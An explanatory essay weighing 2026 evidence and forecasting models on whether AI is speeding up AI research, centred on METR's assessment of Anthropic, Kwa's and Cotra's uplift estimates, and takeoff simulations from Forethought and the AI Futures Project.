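Anthropic announced an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The old trend would have added only 2.6 points in those two months, so Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points ahead of the trend, which is four months of progress at the old rate.

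One model's result can make the acceleration look much larger than it is. If the faster trend starts with Opus 4.5, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, progress became 4.3 times as fast, but that figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

A larger model could explain the whole jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. At about 4.5 points per doubling on Epoch's scale, five times the training compute would add about 10 points. Price is only a rough guide to size, and size is only a rough guide to training compute, but the estimate leaves little need for another explanation. If so, Anthropic made some of its future gains early and couldn't repeat the jump with every model.

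The choice of tests may also have mattered. Todd thinks Anthropic's index contains more coding and other practical computer work than Epoch's public version, and Anthropic may have worked especially hard on those skills. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the scores to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for the industry. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the conversion isn't an independent test because it uses the same Anthropic data. The conversion is mainly useful for comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and Google's. If it is accurate, Anthropic's jump could have been real but have only brought it level with its competitors.

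Todd also considered whether AI had learned general skills such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. If it had, an AI that can finish a project lasting weeks might soon manage one lasting months, and progress would keep accelerating. The same reader objected that junior programmers who can complete a task of several weeks don't automatically become good at leading projects that last years.

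Faster research through AI assistance is the least likely explanation. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It didn't publish the details, so most outsiders can't check this. But Todd reached a similar conclusion because the earlier models weren't helping Anthropic's staff enough to triple the pace of progress. Mythos Preview may therefore be an example of a jump without a feedback loop, although a far smaller one than Byrnes expects.

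Soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This fits the idea that size made the difference, since leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new class of models larger than Opus. But one large model doesn't easily explain METR's later estimate that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled.

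## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

To tell whether AI is making AI research faster, researchers need evidence about how much of the work AI does, how much faster people work with its help, and how quickly the resulting models improve. A single jump in test scores is not enough. Most of the detailed public evidence is about Anthropic.

### Shares of the work

Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October that the share had passed 90% in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

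The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours on a program. If Claude now writes 90% of it, but the engineer spends eight hours giving instructions and correcting mistakes, the job goes only 1.25 times as fast. If the instructions and corrections take one hour, it goes ten times as fast with the same 90% share. The share can also rise because Claude writes programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, which doesn't speed up the rest of the work.

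The 26% figure has the same problem. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But people still spend time supervising what Claude leads, and Claude also helps with what people lead, so the real speed-up could be smaller or larger. The change in the figure over time is more useful. If the ratings are consistent, the share of research Anthropic handed over to Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months.

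Tests can measure a speed-up directly, but only on the task tested. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already made most speed-ups of this kind in the code for real training runs, so the company couldn't expect to train its next model 52 times as fast.

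### What staff report about their own speed

In a March 2026 survey, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, writing and thinking. It describes a benefit that large as very unlikely.

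People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved enough since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

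METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so leaving them out makes the benefit look too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

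Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys in its safety reports. In its February 2026 risk report, it used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it, a possibility that Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

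By October, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal emoji polls on the company's Slack. On average, respondents said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Inferring a speed-up from eight times the code

A count of finished work avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of the code. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much of the gain was real, though some METR colleagues disagree with the note.

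Kwa treats research as a combination of coding and everything else. In the simplest version, a researcher's uplift is:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is a half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

The formula treats coding and other research work as moderately easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity σ of 1. Kwa found that other values hardly change the result:

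| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If more code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers who can code faster will spend most of the time they save on something else, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel out when the amount of code grows by a factor of about e², or roughly 7.4.

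That coincidence may no longer hold. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But if M is 45, Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5 and about 12 when σ is 2. The result also depends heavily on β, which Kwa chose after asking people what seemed reasonable. With eight times the code, the uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7.

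The larger doubt is whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also write programs of little use because AI makes them easy to write, or because coding with AI is fun. At METR, someone might now redo a project's whole statistical analysis just to check one result.

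Kwa's central guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Research also needs computing power, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. By this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Kwa's estimate could be right even though Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress.

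### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, but didn't ask to try those models.

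Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

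The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic staff could first use it. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. This wider range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

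When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They drew on evidence besides the index, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic argued that these could help its competitors go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had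 several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR also looked for the cause, and was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started expanding its training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI had contributed a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it about 1.8-fold. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

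AI was still mainly helping people do research. It couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute about experiment compute, but outsiders can't use it to settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

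If METR is right about the causes, AI's contribution grew over the year, as it would if the feedback loop were getting stronger. But the 80% figure is a guess about one moment, and a doubled pace could still be a one-off speed-up.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

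The calculation assumes that progress depends on effective compute and that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from more chips and two from better software. Twice the pace means eight doublings a year. Chips still supply two, so software has to supply six, three times as many as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

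Cotra assumes that research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of 1 between them. If experiment compute also stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the factor by which software progress increases. A two- to threefold increase in software progress therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips grew fast enough to make up for this at the old pace. At the new pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to sustain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, adding that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

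An uplift of 10 would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes for everyone else, rather than giving each of them a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

The table shows how much the result depends on the first two steps. It assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress, and it leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

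| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 125 |

METR's plausible range for the overall pace therefore allows an uplift below 3 or above 20, even if Cotra's other assumptions are right. The assumed elasticity matters just as much. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, extra labour could at most double research output, so labour alone couldn't have made software progress 2.5 times as fast.

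The adjustment for harder ideas could also be much bigger than Cotra's. Suppose r is 1, software efficiency used to triple every year, and software has now been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency would be about 2.3 times as high as on the old path, and research effort would have to be 2.3 times as high to match. With equal weights, that takes another fivefold increase in labour, for a total uplift of more than 30. An uplift that large is hard to believe, so the doubling may be an overestimate or one of the assumptions may be wrong.

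Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported on Slack, but both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the match isn't strong support. Kwa's estimate for the spring was only about 2.5, though it counted only help with coding, and AI improved over the summer. The later figure of 45 times as much code could fit an uplift of 10 only if code can replace other research work fairly easily.

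### Which doubts the assessment answers

Newer unreleased models make it much less likely that the acceleration was a single jump at Mythos Preview, because their scores stayed on the faster trend. Before November, a sceptic could reasonably hold that view, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it still works if you look only at released models. METR also largely answers the suggestion that bigger training runs explain the doubling, at least for readers who trust its account of data they can't see.

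The assessment doesn't rule out that Anthropic was catching up, as Ramez Naam's conversion of its scores to Epoch's scale suggested. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, also suggests this. Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes any later improvement look bigger. An acceleration of 1.4 would still matter, but it would be a 40% increase over the old pace, compared with 90% for an acceleration of 1.9.

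A faster trend can also start with a human invention. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability: its own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's judgement about causes therefore matters as much as its estimate of the pace, and is harder for outsiders to check.

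Benchmark tuning also remains a problem. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, but Forecasting AI Futures also raises the suspicion that Anthropic works especially hard on the tests in its own index. The published evidence doesn't show which is right. Even without tuning, a score can overstate how useful a model is. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests.

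Actual discoveries are much harder to tune for. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the rate of discovery had changed since language models arrived. Such records can show whether AI is helping people find new things, but they are less useful for measuring the pace inside one company, which may keep its best discoveries about AI secret.

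Anthropic also had a financial reason to make its progress look fast. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its unaudited figures on code and productivity within days of filing to go public. METR's involvement partly answers this concern, since outsiders chose the methods and reached a similar conclusion. But they depended on Anthropic for the data, and Anthropic decided what they could publish.

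### Work that is hard to score

The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. On 20 November, METR updated its measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that performance on some kinds of task was still improving exponentially.

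Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

Progress is also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person, which is easy to check for an hour of programming but expensive for a project lasting months. When too few people have tried a task, researchers have to estimate the time. Open-ended work needs expert graders, who may disagree. The best models already score so high on older tests that a better model can't score much higher. An index made up of such tests could fail to show an acceleration, while one that mainly covers the skills that are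 easiest to train could overstate it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, to reach the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

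In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

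METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

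METR's estimate of about 2 doesn't quite prove Cotra right, because METR used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If the policy's baseline is 20% higher than METR's, twice METR's baseline is only about 1.7 times the policy's. But the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, so the company doesn't have to wait for conclusive test scores.

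## Models that forecast the length of the final stretch

Forecasters simulate the whole feedback loop to estimate how much time is left before superintelligence, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 isn't enough on its own. They use measurements where they have them and guesses for the rest.

An early example is the model Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023, which measures takeoff as the time from 20% automation to 100%. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows, which speeds up the research. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson never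 claimed that the model described the period after full automation well, and later models focus on that period.

### Forethought's simulation with a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts at full automation. A company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person, so it has 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips then stays the same. The simulation needs four inputs:

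- Initial speed-up: how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought's range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- Returns to research effort (r): 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. These values already allow for the shortage of experiment compute.
- Distance to the limits of software: how much more efficient software could still become, from a million times to 10^16 times.
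- Diminishing returns to parallel labour: how much researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. This input affects the results less than the other three.

Each run picks a random value for every input and then simulates successive doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

This steady fall means most runs don't accelerate for long. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and software can still improve ten-billion-fold, which is about 33 doublings. After six doublings, r is below 1 and progress starts to slow. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for about 24 doublings.

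Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion would probably fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. The table compares the model's results with the chance that the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

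| Progress | Software speed-up needed | Chance that the initial speed-up is enough | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | about 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | about 20% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | about 40% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | about 10% |

Over a full year, the model gives almost the same results as a constant pace would, presumably because some runs accelerate while others slow down. The feedback loop matters more for the fastest few months, where it roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress. The 60% figure therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which is largely a matter of opinion.

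One source of estimates for the initial speed-up is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with five AI researchers. They guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with an average of 5, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. When they separately estimated the gains from sources such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was almost three times as high, at 14, or 28-fold for software.

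Three years of progress would be a large change, since it took about that long to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and this time the starting point would be AI that matches top experts at AI research. Forethought also cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed.

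The estimate of how far software can improve is the weakest input. A critic asked in an online discussion why Forethought had guessed that the brain's learning method could improve 3- to 30-fold, rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold. The critic thought the equations and simulations made such guesses look much firmer than they were and would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence behind the forecast.

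Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length went to estimating each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions down as numbers lets readers see them and try their own. He agreed that the range for the limits should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely, and he removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

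The criticism hardly affects the three-year result, because three years of progress needs only a thousandfold improvement and even the lowest limit allows a millionfold one. It matters much more for the extreme cases. Forethought says that 30 years of progress won't fit into one year without a major change in how AI works, but this follows directly from the limits put into the model, since 30 years would need a 10^30-fold improvement and the highest limit is 10^16.

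### *AI 2027* and the model that replaced its forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a much faster takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

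The takeoff forecast started with how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up their work. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that median case.

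In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from current systems to superintelligence in three stages.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length that the forecasters think would be enough. It adjusts the trend for growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.

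In the second stage, AI can write all the code for experiments but still lags behind the best people in research taste. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends on how much the company learns from each experiment. The stage ends when the company has a superhuman AI researcher.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving its research taste. The result depends mainly on three inputs. The first is how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put at 3.7 times. The second is how fast AI's taste improves, which the forecasters estimated from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. The third is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that growing difficulty,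 progress accelerates even without more chips or better coding.

With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. But doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 30 months in Lifland's median case and 11 months at the *AI 2027* rate. Unlike Forethought's simulation, this model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which shortens the slower takeoffs.

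Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and companies with a huge AI workforce could switch to research that needs less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo also expected a faster takeoff than the model forecast. He trusted the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of the automated coder, and thought disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than the exact inputs.

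The new model also moved the median date for fully automated coding from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, without ideas getting harder to find. A programming error also made AI start helping too early in the old model.

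### The revisions of April and August 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again in April. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

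Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and perhaps no finite one would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways to predict when such a coder will arrive, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI.

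A simple version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI was making programmers twice as fast in August 2026, the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, would move the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 would move it to May 2029.

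Time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Their overall forecasts for the automated coder still differed greatly, especially about how late it might arrive:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
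|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August version also made takeoff somewhat slower. In earlier versions, a simulated company could use software improvements immediately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* requires the company to train a new model first. Brendan Halstead also suspected that real research contained other slow steps that the model missed, so he set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of his simulations. But he capped the length of many slow takeoffs to account for faster chip production.

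Another check on the forecasts is to compare *AI 2027* with later events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's year-long takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, they put the pace at 70% to 90%. The figure depends on how they weight the predictions, and in February it was 75% when they averaged them individually rather than by category.

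### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues then calculated from figures in METR's report on Anthropic that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

They responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the full model, which keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate:

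| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending AI's growing contribution per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
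| Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

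The methods' agreement is less independent than the table suggests, because several rely on data from Anthropic and two can use the same staff reports. Most also leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

The February date depends on METR's estimate being right and on the acceleration having the cause the model assumes. The filter discards almost all the simulations and keeps the few in which AI became good at research early. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The TasteVal results are consistent with that, but AI's poor scores on the TASTE test are not. If the acceleration had some other cause, the filter would keep the wrong simulations. The date also moves later if the simulations have to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because AI's effect grows more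 slowly in those simulations than in most that match only the November figure.

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and mistakes in how their model works as possible reasons for its failure. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The lack of an explanation is a serious weakness in the filtered forecast, which uses the same model and input ranges that had made the November result look so unlikely.

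They also calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, it had been further behind the scenario than the other measures they graded. AI improved in the meantime, but the size of the reversal also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

### Disagreements about the November forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the forecasters read too much into METR's report. METR studied only AI research, but AI that beats experts in every field may need data that companies can't collect quickly. The AI Futures Model treats the step from AI research to every other field as more of the same progress, and METR's evidence can't show whether that is correct.

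Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. METR ruled out this kind of explanation only for training compute. Under a formula from Greenblatt, twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the total pace has doubled, other factors would then need to explain only a 1.6-fold increase.

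Tadepalli also questions the staff reports, calculating that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast as they did with the older model. This question is more concrete than asking people how productive they feel, but the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave compared with no AI.

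ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, used a variant of the AI Futures Model to test how much a slower kind of judgement would matter. The variant separates predicting whether a method will work at larger scale from judging whether a good test score reflects real value. In the original, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the judgement about real value improves by only half a standard deviation instead, AI that beats top experts arrives in February 2029 rather than June 2027. Making one input six times slower therefore delays the result by 20 months, which is a long time for anyone preparing for it but still leaves a fast takeoff.

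*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares *AI 2027* with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. The scenario's figures were more than 110 times too high for both companies. If time horizons double every 131 days, a gap that large amounts to a delay of nearly two and a half years. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, so the delay may be getting longer. However, everyday company work is messier than the tests behind METR's trend, and AI could still speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks.

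Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Better AI has added much more research labour than he expected. That labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest views about compute limits. A shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the outcome "could go either way".

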